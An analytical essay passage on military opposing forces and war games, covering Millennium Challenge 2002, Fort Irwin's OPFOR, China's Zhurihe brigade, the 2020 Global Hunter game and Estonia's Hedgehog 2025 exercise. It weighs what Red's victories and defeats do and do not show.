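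This is good evidence that modern American warships can defeat the missiles and drones they have faced, but much weaker evidence that the ships of 2002 would have survived a single massed salvo at close range. The defenders have had more than two decades to improve their interceptors, radars and tactics, and the attackers in 2026 had already been heavily bombarded. The swarming boats of the popular story also mattered little in 2002. Van Riper's own report lists small boats among the weapons that had "minimal effects", and he told the press that cruise missiles caused most of the losses. Shooting down drones and stopping speedboats in 2026 would therefore not show that ships could have stopped the cruise missiles in the simulation.

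At the end of April, Iran was still keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed to almost all traffic, something Red could not do according to the official result of 2002. Just Security puts the flow at four or five ships a day, compared with hundreds before the war, and on 27 April the White House said it was examining Iran's latest proposal for reopening the strait. Blue had achieved its aim of reopening the shipping lanes by 15 August 2002, but only in the second half of the exercise, when Red no longer chose its own moves. That scripting was already enough reason to distrust the official result, and Iran's closure of the strait is another good reason.

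A navy can protect its own ships and still fail to keep a strait open, because merchant ships have no Aegis system and their owners and insurers can decide against the voyage. The long argument over whether Red sank 16 ships or 19 has very little bearing on whether a navy can keep a strait open.

The closest match between 2002 and 2026 is in how the weaker side organised its command. Iran's Revolutionary Guard has 31 provincial commands, each authorised in advance to launch its own attacks. It kept fighting after the opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Abbas Araghchi described some units as isolated and acting on orders issued beforehand, though his remark isn't conclusive because, as foreign minister, he has an interest in disowning particular attacks. The Guard's command structure and continued attacks make Van Riper's picture of an enemy who prepares to fight without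 interceptable communications look realistic, and the scripting cell's assumption about telephones look worse. They don't show that Iran copied him. Just Security itself traces the Guard's methods to the war with Iraq in the 1980s and decades of preparation since.

The article also claims that American planners in 2026 repeated the mirror-imaging of 2002 and expected Iran's forces to become easy to read once their headquarters were gone, but it gives no evidence from the planners. Western analysts had been writing about the Guard's provincial commands for well over a decade, so the planners probably knew about them. They may still have planned as if Iran would fight differently, but only the planning documents could show whether they did.

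## Permanent opposing forces in the United States and China

The US Army's National Training Center has a permanent opposing force, with which Major General Cash compared Red in Millennium Challenge 2002. Van Riper's team played the enemy for three weeks, but the center's soldiers do it for years. They become very good at it, and they need a standard description of how the enemy fights, which new arrivals can learn and successive brigades can train against. China set up a similar force in 2014, apparently with Western armies in mind.

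### A resident enemy in the Mojave Desert

US Army brigades fight mock battles against a resident opposing force (OPFOR) at the National Training Center, a stretch of desert about the size of Rhode Island at Fort Irwin, California. The Army created the centre in 1981 to prepare units to "win the first fight", according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy.

The Army's example came from air combat. Over Vietnam, US Navy pilots were shooting down only about two enemy aircraft for each one they lost, compared with six or eight in Korea. The Navy then founded its Top Gun school, where instructors imitated enemy tactics and did their best to win. The ratio rose to twelve to one, though better missiles probably helped. *What Are We Afraid Of?* (Cancian 2002), a Marine colonel's attack on his own service's training, cites an Air Force finding that pilots had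 a 60 per cent chance of surviving their first engagement and a 90 per cent chance by their tenth. The Army wanted training in the desert to give its soldiers the experience of their first battles.

The Army also wanted data. In a November 1976 speech quoted in Modern War Institute's *A Clearer Mirror*, Major General Paul Gorman, one of the centre's two main architects, complained that the Army did not know itself because ordinary units sent in so little information from realistic simulated combat. At Fort Irwin, weapons fire laser beams, sensors on soldiers and vehicles register the hits, and computers record the battle for a blunt review afterwards.

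In the 1980s two American battalions, one infantry and one tank, served as the OPFOR. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment took over in the 1990s and still has the job. For years the OPFOR played the army of Krasnovia, an invented country whose troops used Soviet organisation and tactics.

The training scenario deliberately handicapped the Krasnovians. *Opposing Forces (OPFOR)*, an Army paper that Lovering, Capllonch and Connelly wrote soon after the Soviet collapse, explains that the OPFOR regiment was always the supporting effort of its division, which was itself the supporting effort of its army. A Soviet army gave most of its artillery and aircraft to the main effort, so a regiment on a secondary axis could plausibly have little of either. The trainers wanted tanks and infantry to decide the battle, and the scenario let them limit the OPFOR's firepower without breaking Soviet doctrine. The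 drawback was that visiting units did not practise against the main effort, where Soviet commanders would have concentrated their strength.

### What the OPFOR's victories show

The OPFOR usually wins, but nobody has published a complete record. In *A Clearer Mirror*, two Army officers, Jon Bate and Theo Lipsky, write that the Army does not systematically collect results from its training centres. They compiled data on 56 battles by hand from more than 500 documents. Cancian had praised the Army for refusing to "dumb down" the OPFOR, but Bate and Lipsky write that the centres' senior trainers often adjust its intensity to suit the visiting unit's proficiency. Even a complete win-loss record would therefore reflect both the visiting units' skill and the trainers' adjustments.

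The best public figures are about 40 years old and come from *Applying the National Training Center Experience* (Goldsmith and Hodges, 1987), a study for the RAND Corporation. Goldsmith and Hodges used the written reports that trainers gave to 17 visiting task forces. They classified 113 battles by whether the attack succeeded and whether the attacker's scouts had found the defender's positions. Their table leaves out 17 battles in which they could not judge the scouting.

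| Attacker | Scouting | Attacks | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPFOR | Good | 28 | 26 |
| OPFOR | Poor | 5 | 0 |
| Visiting unit | Good | 13 | 9 |
| Visiting unit | Poor | 50 | 4 |

The OPFOR scouted well in 85 per cent of its attacks and the visitors in 21 per cent of theirs. Visitors won about two-thirds of the time when they scouted well and 8 per cent of the time when they did not. Much of the OPFOR's superiority in these battles therefore seems to come from finding the other side first.

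Goldsmith and Hodges warned against using the figures to rank the two sides, because the centre is "a training venue, not a testing course". All the OPFOR's attacks were planned regimental assaults, while the visitors also had to make hasty attacks with little time to scout. Goldsmith and Hodges inferred the quality of the OPFOR's scouting from reports on whether the visitors had stopped it. The Army Research Institute analysed 64 similar reports and also found that visiting task forces generally suffered very high casualties.

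Practice explains much of the OPFOR's success. Captain Jake Thomas of the 11th Armored Cavalry told Breaking Defense's *California jammin'* (2026) that he had spent seven years with the regiment and fought eight to ten simulated battles a year, or 56 to 70 in all. *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 2*, an essay by Rosenberger, an Army colonel, gives most credit to the OPFOR commanders' skill at seeing the ground, the enemy and the coming battle. They also know the terrain well. A real Soviet regiment meeting Americans for the first time would have had neither the practice nor the knowledge of the terrain, so the OPFOR reproduced Soviet organisation and tactics much more closely than Soviet proficiency. Its victories are therefore poor evidence of how a war against the Soviet army would have gone, though they are good evidence that American battalions scouted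 badly.

### From Krasnovia to a composite enemy

The Soviet Union's collapse left the OPFOR portraying an army that no longer existed. Fort Irwin updated its model, and an undated briefing by the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, titled "The Krasnovian Army Has Changed!", presents the regiment as the 60th Guards Motorized Rifle Division. The Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where light infantry train, was already using an "Atlantican" enemy that, according to Lovering and colleagues, blended selected capabilities of 16 Third World armies.

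The Army later applied that approach much more widely. Its TC 7-100 series of training circulars describes an enemy that combines regular troops, guerrillas and criminals. The Decisive Action Training Environment gives exercise planners a setting of invented countries and armed groups. TRADOC G2's *Opposing Force (OPFOR) Threat Tactics Course Student Handbook* (2020), from the intelligence staff of the Army's training command, quotes the underlying regulation, which says that the OPFOR should be "non-cooperative, free-thinking" and that its tactics, doctrine and equipment should represent a composite of the forces that soldiers might meet.

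A composite is practical because trainers can use it without relying on secret intelligence or offending a foreign government, and can have visiting units face tanks one day and insurgents the next. But it is almost impossible to show that a composite is wrong. An analyst could compare the Krasnovians with Soviet manuals and exercises, but the Atropian Army, the handbook's example of a regular force, is not modelled on any single real army.

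Under "OPFOR mindset", the handbook also lists a willingness to accept high casualties and a preference for human over technical solutions. These traits may fit some of the insurgents American soldiers fought in the 2000s, but they are an odd fit for a Chinese army investing heavily in missiles and electronic warfare. An OPFOR commander who takes the list literally will be using doctrine to assign a character to an enemy that is only a composite of real ones.

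The Army has since moved back towards imitating particular opponents. In March 2021 its training officials said they were working on a new vehicle for Fort Irwin to replicate Russian or Chinese ones (*NTC's New OPFOR Combat Vehicles Will Look and Perform Like Modern Enemy*, 2021). In 2026 the intelligence staff published an account of how a Chinese brigade would fight an American one.

### From an intelligence report to a company's orders

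It takes several steps to turn knowledge of a foreign army into instructions for the soldiers who imitate it. The examples here come from different programmes, but they fit together roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence analysts describe a real army. T2COM G2's *How China Fights Against a U.S. Army Brigade Combat Team* (2026) sets out a Chinese heavy brigade's attack by the clock. It isolates the American brigade over the preceding week, advances and pins it down in the first four hours, and seeks a decision in the next four. An appendix lists Chinese equipment to emulate.
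2. Scenario writers give the army a fictional identity. Eyland and Dutta (2025), in *Olvanan Southern Fleet Marine Expeditionary Force Red Book*, written for the Australian Army, describe a marine force belonging to "Olvana", which can project power from its mainland to the first island chain. The geography leaves little doubt about the original.
3. Doctrine writers reduce the enemy's behaviour to a set of standard tactics. The handbook has six for attack, such as the ambush and the raid, and four for defence.
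4. They divide each tactic into functions and tasks. Scouts, for example, must pin down the other side's security troops, find their targets, make sensor contact and report.
5. An OPFOR commander assigns a task to a unit. In one of the handbook's examples, a reconnaissance company with an engineer platoon scouts an approach route, to find the defenders' positions and establish whether vehicles can get through.

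Analysts' doubts tend to drop out between the intelligence report and the company commander's task, because the commander needs to know where to go. The task is also so general that almost any army's scouts would do it, so the American officer playing Olvana must fill in the rest, and his own training is the easiest source. A faithful report can thus produce a Red that uses Chinese equipment but thinks like an American captain. The handbook is "not intended to be comprehensive or prescriptive", so whether a commander avoids mirror-imaging depends partly on how well read he is.

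### Drones, jammers and false orders

The OPFOR was using drones years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Jernegan (2016), in *11th ACR Evolves the Operational Environment*, shows a drone standing in for an enemy model as it scouts visiting troops at Fort Irwin. In May 2019 the 11th ACR helped to fly a swarm of 40 drones over a mock town.

By February 2026, the OPFOR was routinely attacking visiting units' communications, according to Breaking Defense. Its jammers range from backpack sets to copies of high-powered Russian systems. Its soldiers find the frequencies of the visitors' drones and watch the video. When inexperienced operators leave their own GPS coordinates on the screen, the OPFOR launches a simulated strike on them. It also uses AI to clone visiting commanders' voices from online videos, then broadcasts false orders in those voices.

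The jamming never cuts visiting units off completely, because they have up to three backup networks. But the backups are slower and lack the digital map that shows where everyone is. Commanders then fall behind events and commit their troops piecemeal, and the OPFOR defeats them one group at a time.

Much of this resembles the war in Ukraine, where both armies jam each other and hunt drone operators by their signals. The copied Russian jammers are the clearest link. How much else the OPFOR borrowed from Ukraine is less clear. It had been using drones for years, and Colonel Kevin Black, the regiment's commander, describes the AI deceptions as something his soldiers tested themselves.

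### Exercises that the home side had to win

The Chinese army reverses the usual colours, calling its own units Red and the stand-in enemy the Blue Force, because it grew out of the Red Army.

For decades, the opposing force in Chinese military exercises was expected to lose. *The Evolution of the PLA's Red-Blue Exercises* (Logan, 2017), which draws mostly on Chinese military newspapers, reports that organisers often gave the home side, Red, important information about its opponent and designed scenarios so that it would always win. The newspapers complained of the belief that "Red must always win, Blue must always lose". Units paraded through exercises with large red banners on their vehicles.

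*The Wolves of Zhurihe* (Li 2015) explains why this suited everyone. Ordinary units took short turns as the enemy and had little experience of the role. An officer whose unit beat a prestigious visitor might offend that unit's generals, which could end his career in an army that runs on patronage. His orders were to delay and obstruct the visitors but not defeat them, so a visiting commander could waste troops in bad attacks with no risk of losing. Changing the rules alone would not have fixed this, because the officers playing the enemy had no reason to use any freedom they received.

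In March 2014 the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body led by Xi Jinping that runs the armed forces, issued a directive on making training more realistic. By then the army had already created a permanent brigade to play the enemy at Zhurihe, a training base in the deserts of Inner Mongolia. The brigade's commander, Colonel Xia Minglong, called earlier training "overly formal, with little achieved". The army forbade recriminations against the brigade and encouraged units to report their defeats.

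### The Wolves of Zhurihe

Sources disagree about the brigade's number. Tearline's *Infrastructure Developments for Training China's Army*, Li and Logan all call it the 195th Mechanized Infantry Brigade. First Lieutenant Bryson Curtin, in the *Marine Corps Gazette* (2021), calls it the 159th Combined Arms Brigade and cites a 2017 article in *The Diplomat*. The number 195 is almost certainly right, because the brigade's frustrated opponents adopted the slogan "crush 195", and 159 looks like a slip that swaps the last two digits. "Combined arms" is probably the newer title, since the army reorganised its fighting brigades under that name in 2017.

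The brigade's first big test was Stride 2014, an annual exercise for which the army sent leading brigades from across the country to Zhurihe. Li lists six battles, of which the visitors lost five. He records the sixth, fought by the 68th Mechanized Brigade, as a "win/draw". A captain led the improvised battalion that achieved this result, because simulated fire had killed his superiors. Most visiting units had lost 30 to 50 per cent of their strength before they met the opposing force, and several of the losing brigades had some of the army's newest tanks.

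Logan counts six defeats and one win. The difference may come from a seventh brigade, which Li thinks the organisers used for a trial run. The newspaper Logan cites for the count is dated February 2014, more than three months before the exercise began, so at least one detail there is wrong.

Logan gives the brigade's cumulative record as 31 wins and 2 losses. His source dates from April 2016, before that summer's exercise, so the 33 engagements must come from the first two years. Some of them may not have been part of Stride, since the army held at least 20 exercises of various kinds at Zhurihe in 2014 alone.

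Popular Science's *Stride 2015* (2015) reports that moderators told the brigade where the visiting forces were and gave it simulated airstrikes and an occasional nuclear strike. Li describes visiting units coming under simulated air, chemical and nuclear attack as soon as they reached their assembly areas, and being unable to use advanced reconnaissance. In earlier exercises, organisers had instead leaked the simulated enemy's position to its opponents.

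This is defensible as training. Troops who have known only easy victories may learn more from a week of bombardment, which serves the same purpose as Fort Irwin's jamming. In 2015 the organisers split each battle into three rounds, which Li thinks may have been meant to let visitors correct their mistakes. But a record of 31 wins to 2 under those conditions can't show how a Chinese brigade would do against an American one, or prove that Chinese exercises have become free play. Xi had demanded realism, and the official press celebrated the defeats as proof of it, so the brigade's victories suited the authorities much as the home side's victories had earlier suited the generals.

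Visiting units' small successes against the brigade became news. In 2016 one unit "killed" the brigade's new commander, Senior Colonel Man Guangzhi, but still lost. A survey from NDU Press (2019), the US National Defense University's publisher, found that Chinese army units "routinely come in second" in their own exercises.

### How American is the Blue Force?

American writers tend to describe the brigade as a copy of US forces. *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), by the T2COM G2 intelligence staff, states that the brigade's structure resembles that of a US combined arms brigade, but cites no source for the comparison. The US Army has no formation with that name; the nearest equivalent is an armored brigade combat team. Curtin adds that the brigade's soldiers read American manuals, including the *Ranger Handbook*, and wear American-style camouflage. Wang writes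 in the newspaper report *China’s PLA commanders come out in force as troops chase perfect response* that the brigade simulates US and NATO commands.

The evidence that the Chinese brigade imitates American forces is more mixed. Li found signs in open sources that it sometimes uses doctrine like that of American brigades, but official media had never acknowledged this. Its own vehicles in 2014 were mostly obsolete, including Type 59 tanks, a design from the 1950s. Li thought the laser equipment might let these count as American M1 tanks, which would reproduce an M1's gun and armour but not its speed or its crew's view of the battlefield. Xia said it was hard to find and keep officers versed in "foreign combat doctrine". According to reports that Logan cites, the brigade represents a "standardized" enemy for measuring every visiting unit, not a particular country. The mock-ups at Zhurihe,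 which include Taiwan's Presidential Office Building and a one-third-scale Eiffel Tower, are also inconclusive.

It seems likely that the brigade borrows American organisation and some American tactics, and that the organisers adjust the rest to make the exercises harder for visiting units. The US Army does not normally launch frequent nuclear strikes on a single brigade, for example. Even a close copy of the manuals would reproduce only how American units intend to fight. At Fort Irwin in the 1980s, real battalions fell far short of their own doctrine and scouted badly in four attacks out of five.

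### Fight by the manual or fight to win

At one American war game, observers from the Office of the Secretary of Defense asked the Red commander, Ian Sullivan, how much better he was than the real enemy would be. Sullivan, a senior civilian intelligence officer at the Army's training command, had played in 12 war games in five years and led Red in nine. In *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, Sullivan (2024) recalls answering that his team was probably better, because it understood Blue as well as it understood Red and he could have taken over Blue's side on the spot.

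The observers seemed satisfied, but the answer is a little worrying, because a Red that has seen Blue's methods in game after game knows things that a real enemy would have to discover. Sullivan defends this by saying that Blue's staff are often trying out their war plan for the first time, and that an experienced Red can show them what they have not imagined. He wants Red to fight "in the style the adversary would undertake" rather than simply to win, and calls this a narrow path. He quotes Dale Rielage, a US naval officer who also specialised in playing Red, as saying that the value of a war game depends largely on Red's quality. He also recalls that Admiral Nimitz asked his intelligence officer in the Second World War to be the "Admiral Nagumo of my staff". Nimitz wanted Nagumo's point of view rather than the best plan a clever American could make with Nagumo's ships.

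The strongest case for a Red force that faithfully copies a real enemy is that the enemy's weaknesses are worth practising against. Boyer and Battersby (2025), in *Differences in Russian Military Planning Underscore Importance of “Thinking Red”*, describe a Russian staff that uses historical ratios to calculate the forces it needs, traditionally about three to one to attack a fortified position. Junior commanders then carry out rehearsed drills and make few decisions. A Russian regiment's operations section has 5 people, compared with 56 in an American Stryker brigade. Boyer and Battersby warn that using the American planning process to imitate Russian planning risks mirror-imaging. They teach a method that starts from the functions a force must perform and works out which units will carry them out.

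They also concede that a more faithful Red may be less flexible and easier to beat. But Blue may still learn as much from an easier fight. If Russian companies really do wait for orders, Blue ought to learn how to exploit the delay. It will not learn that at Fort Irwin, where visiting units face a demanding opponent with Russian jammers and an American style of command. Colonel Black's proudest claim is that his junior leaders act on their own when the network fails, as the ideal American company commander would.

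The case against relying on manuals is that enemies change, and their manuals fall out of date or describe an ideal rather than actual practice. Russian troops in Ukraine changed their tactics repeatedly after 2022, and an OPFOR trained on the previous year's account would have been using outdated tactics. Kent's objection to the doctrinaire mock Kremlin staff also applies.

Marine Corps critics object to scripting, a cruder fault than excessive faithfulness. Cancian complained in 2002 that the enemy in a typical Marine exercise had instructions on when to resist and when to fall back. In the Marine Corps Gazette (2019), Major Paul Croom called the OPFOR a "prop" that follows a script. It often had no supply problems, no working command system worth attacking and hardly any intelligence effort of its own. Croom blames staffing as much as timidity. Many Marine OPFORs are temporary, and a unit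 that has to lend people to play the enemy will not send its best, much as Chinese units gained nothing by playing the enemy well. Curtin's complaint is closer to mirror-imaging. He writes that Marines design exercises around what they would do in the enemy's place, so the Corps ends up "fighting itself".

China's navy made almost the same complaint about its own war games. Sullivan quotes Rear Admiral Shen Jinlong, a former head of its Naval Command College, as saying that the Chinese and American sides "were like twins", even in their operational thinking. The college set up a Blue Team Center to study how American commanders think.

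To counter mirror-imaging, the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory built a platoon-sized OPFOR in 2016 with a deliberately non-American identity, based on no single country. Its members read secret and public material on likely enemies, and each invented a detailed persona. They then studied the visiting unit's weaknesses and organised themselves to exploit them. Croom reports that the experiment revealed vulnerabilities in the Corps' own habits, but gives no figures. The laboratory could not say where such a force should permanently belong. As with the Quantico lieutenants, the invented personas may reflect only American ideas of foreigners.

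Trainers reply that units must learn the standard fight before they meet a brilliant opponent. Lovering and colleagues defended the Krasnovians' limited firepower as part of a "measured and purposeful approach". Cancian accepts much of this. He writes that drills make routine actions fast, and that Quantico's experiments in the 1980s showed that exercises range from fully scripted to fully free, with the right place depending on the purpose. But he objects that units rarely get to the free fight. To check whether an exercise is really free play, he proposes asking whether the Marine side ever loses. Fort Irwin passes this test easily. Zhurihe passes too, but its opposing force's record of 31 wins to 2 also raises the question of whether visiting units have a realistic chance of winning.

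The two demands conflict less if Red copies the enemy's means but chooses its own plan. An OPFOR imitating a Russian regiment could work with five operations officers, keep to Russian force ratios and limit its companies to drills, while its commander chose where and when to attack. Blue would then face an enemy that tried to surprise it but reacted slowly when surprised. This depends on good intelligence about how the enemy exercises command, which is harder to observe than its tanks.

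Standards that the Chinese army issued for Stride in 2016 judge an enemy unit on whether it resembles the adversary, whether it is realistic and whether it is challenging. These criteria can conflict, since an enemy that resembled a real American brigade might score lower for difficulty than one with an occasional nuclear strike. Logan does not report how the standards weight the three.

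## Opposing forces that won: the 2020 Joint Staff war game and Hedgehog 2025

China's official press treated defeats at Zhurihe as proof that training had become realistic. Some American and European officials have drawn a similar conclusion from their own side's defeats. In October 2020 Red beat Blue in a classified war game run by the US Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Pentagon then rewrote its plan for fighting a major war. In May 2025 Ukrainian drone crews playing the enemy in Estonia did heavy simulated damage to a NATO force. Joint Forces Command had played down the simulated sinking of its fleet in Millennium Challenge 2002, but senior officers and participants presented Red's success in 2020 and 2025 as the main result. They may have been right, but an exercise's rules can favour Red as easily as Blue.

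### The plan that Blue brought to the game

The Joint Warfighting Concept describes how the American services would fight a major war together in about 2030. In *The Long Pivot*, Blythe (2025), a senior Joint Staff historian, traces its first draft to a 2019 Pentagon study called Theories of Victory. Four teams drawn from all the services each wrote a five-page paper on a possible war with China. Some participants compared the result to a Christmas tree on which every service had hung its favourite ornament, because the civilians in charge lacked the expertise to choose between the services' proposals. Mark Esper, the Secretary of Defense, then ordered a concept for defeating the Chinese military. The Joint Staff's J-7 directorate, which develops such concepts, based its draft largely on its work for the study.

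The draft assumed that Blue would always know where everyone was from satellites, sensors and networks, as American forces had in the 1991 Gulf War and every campaign since. General John Hyten, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later called this an "information-dominance structure". Blue also planned to gather its ships and aircraft so they could protect and reinforce one another.

### Global Hunter

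The Joint Staff tested the draft in its 2020 annual Global Integrated Wargame, called Global Hunter. Blythe says only that Blue failed to achieve its objectives and that this showed the shortcomings of the 2019 work. Hyten was much harsher, telling a defence industry audience on 26 July 2021 that the concept had "failed miserably" against an aggressive Red that had studied the United States for 20 years and knew what Blue would do before Blue did it.

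Defense One's *'It Failed Miserably'* (2021) reports that Blue lost access to its networks almost immediately. Its massed forces were then a liability, because an enemy with long-range missiles can hit a concentrated fleet once it knows where the fleet is. In the same speech, also covered in Defense News' *Hyten explains new acquisition directives to industry* (2021), Hyten said that America's real competitors had probably studied the United States with more focus and more people than Red had.

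Little else is public. The Pentagon would not name the game in 2021, and Blythe's article identified it four years later. An unnamed defence official told Defense One that one scenario involved a battle for Taiwan. The Pentagon has not published who played Red, what forces each side had, how many ships and aircraft Blue lost, or how the umpires reached their rulings. Hyten explained the general policy in September 2021, in the Brookings Institution's *A Conversation with Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, when he said that nobody would ever hear the chairman or vice-chairman define a vulnerability in public.

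The most important unknown is how Blue lost its networks. Red's players may have attacked satellites, jammed radios and broken into computers, and the umpires may have judged that enough of these attacks worked. Or the designers may have decided in advance that the networks would fail, to see how Blue coped. Hyten's question, "what happens if right from the beginning that information is not available?", fits either version. In the first, the game offers some evidence that China could cut Blue off, though that evidence is only as good as the umpires' judgement. In the second, it shows only that the draft concept could not survive being cut off. That is still a serious flaw, but the game would not show whether China could exploit it. The organisers would have assumed Blue's failure, much as those of Unified Vision 2001 assumed its success against the buried missiles.

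Hyten had also sounded less certain about the event's value in January 2021. According to Breaking Defense's *COVID Delays Joint Warfighting Concept*, he said that the Joint Staff had planned to hold three major war games and a global exercise by then but had held only one event, which he called "less than satisfactory" because of pandemic restrictions. He didn't name the event, but it was almost certainly Global Hunter. He wanted large games with a "very active" red team before publishing even a first version of the concept. A game that is too small for its organisers' purposes can still expose a bad assumption, but Hyten didn't mention his reservation when he described the defeat in July.

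### What changed after the defeat

Vice Admiral Stuart Munsch, who led the J-7, abandoned much of the draft, and his staff replaced it with an approach called Expanded Maneuver. General Mark Milley, the chairman, signed the revised concept on 31 March 2021. Its main idea is that forces should stay dispersed to survive but still combine their fire. Missiles from a submarine, an aircraft and a battery ashore can arrive together even when the launchers are hundreds of miles apart. Hyten admitted that combining fire in this way would be "unbelievably difficult to do". He also described units that would lose contact with headquarters, carry on under general orders, and reconnect briefly to collect information before disappearing again and firing.

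In July 2021 the council that sets joint requirements for new weapons, chaired by Hyten, issued four directives that the services had to obey. They covered command and control, long-range fire, supply under attack, and information advantage. The lost game only partly explains the directives, though Defense One presented them as a response to it. At Brookings Hyten said that the Joint Staff had picked out these four subjects in late 2019 and early 2020, months before Red won, as "orphans" that nobody had properly defined for all the services. The defeat therefore changed how Blue planned to fight much more clearly than it changed the Pentagon's list of problems to fix.

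The new concept still depended heavily on networks. Hyten wanted forces to be "fully connected to a combat cloud" holding all the information they needed. *Confronting Chaos* (Dougherty 2021) argued that the Pentagon should stop trying to connect every sensor to every weapon, plan for disruption as a normal feature of war, and connect enough sensors to enough weapons under fire. This criticism has some force, because Red, having just cut Blue's network, would presumably attack the replacement too. Hyten's concept partly answers it by having units fight disconnected and reconnect briefly.

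Blythe mentions no second game between the defeat and Milley's signature, so it is unclear whether Expanded Maneuver had beaten any Red when it became official. He does report that the J-7 and the Pentagon's research office checked the chains of sensors and weapons the concept relied on. A September 2022 headline collected under Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Global Integrated Wargame* credits "trans-domain" moves with a better ending to a later game, but it does not show whether Red was equally free to respond. The third version of the concept entered American doctrine in August 2023. A month later, Hyten's successor, Admiral Christopher Grady, was still telling an Air Force audience that winning key battles would require fusing information from sensors in space, in the air and on land, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

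### Why this defeat counted

It was easier to let Red's win stand in Global Hunter because it was a war game, with no paratroopers waiting in North Carolina to take part in an invasion. Live exercises have been handled differently. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, told Breaking Defense (2019) that whenever Red destroyed Blue's command and control in an exercise, "we stop the exercise". Otherwise, nobody else would have got any training. This is reasonable for training, but it meant that Blue seldom learned how to fight without its networks.

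Even when a war game has no live event to protect, its results may be ignored. In the Sigma war games, which senior American officials played between 1962 and 1967, bombing North Vietnam repeatedly led to a costly quagmire. According to an article in War on the Rocks, there is little evidence that the games changed any important decision.

In 2020 the senior officers wanted the result that Red gave them, or at least had little reason to resist it. Hyten had called American satellites "fat, juicy targets" in a speech years earlier, when he led the Air Force's space command, and the defeat confirmed his view. It also came at a useful time, because he was trying to make the services build weapons to joint requirements instead of having the council approve whatever each service proposed. He admitted in Breaking Defense's *The Joint Warfighting Concept Failed, Until It Focused On Space And Cyber*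 that the services had fought the process for six months. He announced the defeat in the speech where he explained the directives to the companies that would build the equipment.

None of this makes his account false. Blythe agrees that Blue lost and that the J-7 dropped much of its work, though he relies partly on interviews with Munsch. But the officers' interest in the result helps explain why Red's victory in 2020 had more effect than Van Riper's. Joint Forces Command would have had to give up its favoured concept if it had accepted the 2002 result, whereas the 2020 result strengthened the officers who reported it in 2021.

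The outsiders' role is harder to judge. Hyten said Red had studied American methods for two decades, which suggests its members were specialists in how Blue operates rather than people who had recently fought China. Like Sullivan's Red teams, they may have learned about Blue partly from its own war games, which a real Chinese staff could not have attended.

### Ukrainian drone crews in Estonia

Ukrainian drone operators with recent combat experience, some of them straight from the front, joined the opposing force in Estonia's Hedgehog exercise of May 2025, which involved more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. The exercise became widely known nine months later through a Wall Street Journal column by Jillian Kay Melchior, *NATO Has Seen the Future and Is Unprepared* (2026). The column's figures describe groups of very different sizes.

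| Figure in the column | What it describes |
|---|---|
| More than 16,000 troops | The whole exercise |
| Several thousand troops, including a British brigade and an Estonian division | The NATO battle group attacking in one scenario |
| About 100 people | An opposing unit of Estonians and Ukrainians |
| About 10 Ukrainians | One team within the opposing force |
| 17 armoured vehicles and 30 strikes on other targets, in about half a day | That team's simulated results |
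| Two battalions in a day | An Estonian participant's summary of what the opposing force achieved |

The table does not show that ten Ukrainians destroyed two battalions, though popular retellings often say so by combining the fourth row with the last. A mechanised battalion has several dozen armoured vehicles, so the 17 that the team hit would be a heavy loss for one battalion but far less than the loss of two. The other strikes may have hit headquarters or supply trucks, and a battalion can stop functioning long before it loses everything. The two-battalion claim comes from Aivar Hanniotti, who led the opposing unit of about 100 and coordinated drones for the Estonian Defence League, a volunteer force. He was well placed to see what happened, but he was judging his own side's success. None of the figures describes the exercise as a whole.

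Lieutenant Colonel Arbo Probal, who heads the Estonian military's programme for unmanned systems, told Melchior that the military's aim was to create friction and stress and to overload the troops mentally as soon as possible. The opposing force was therefore meant to overwhelm the troops. The result shows that it did so, but it does not follow that a Russian attack would have the same effect.

The column says little about how umpires decided that a drone had destroyed a vehicle, so the team's 47 strikes are hard to judge. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research centre, estimated in 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones fail to reach their targets. If all 47 strikes had required such drones, and each target needed only one to get through, a real team would have had to launch between about 120 and 235 of them (47 ÷ 0.4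 and 47 ÷ 0.2). Ten people would have struggled to do that in half a day. If the umpires had already allowed for jamming and failures, the result would be much more impressive. Ukrainian brigades do use drones in such numbers, so the calculation is about what ten people can do, not whether drones can stop an attack.

The evidence that the attackers were easy to find depends less on the umpires. Participants told Melchior that the attacking troops moved about without disguise and parked their tents and vehicles in the open. Hanniotti said that more than 30 drones were flying over less than 10 square kilometres and that his side found vehicles easily. The Ukrainians also used Delta, their army's system for collecting reports from many sources and passing targets to crews who can hit them. An enemy who can see a parked column can also shell it, whatever the right hit rate. As at Fort Irwin in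 the 1980s, the side that found the other first had most of the advantage.

The warning was hard to dismiss because the crews had learned their methods in combat. But those methods were Ukrainian, and Estonia is worried about Russia's army. Russian drone units have also become very capable, but they may find targets and pass orders differently. Hedgehog is therefore better evidence that NATO units were easy to find than of how ready they were for a Russian brigade.

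### When Red's victory misleads

Sceptics make two complaints, one about the rules and one about the people who publicise the result. An essay republished by the Hoover Institution illustrates the first. In the early twentieth century, supporters of air power wanted aircraft included in games at the US Army War College. The controllers restricted what the aircraft could do, so they had little effect on the result, and opponents of air power then cited the games as evidence against buying more. Generous rules would just as easily have produced evidence for buying more. A Red whose missiles always work, or whose troops never run short of fuel, will win more often than it should.

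The same essay advises readers to look at who convened a game, who played and why its sponsors made it public. It points out that in 2020 the Pentagon revealed a game about Russian tactical nuclear weapons when supporters of new American ones had little time left to secure funding. The same questions apply to Hyten's speech, in which he chose to describe a classified defeat while asking industry and the services to follow his directives.

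An earlier episode annoyed critics more because it included a cost estimate. In 2019 David Ochmanek, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, said that Blue kept losing RAND's games against Russia and China and that about $24 billion a year would fix the problem. In USNI Blog's *Wargames as Sales Tool?*, a naval blogger complained that officials had once cited war games as proof that a fully networked fleet would dominate. He asked why nobody had announced the opposite result five or ten years earlier, since nothing drastic had changed in that time. Part of the answer, from Work's remark about stopping exercises, is that Red had been winning for years and organisers had cut the event short each time.

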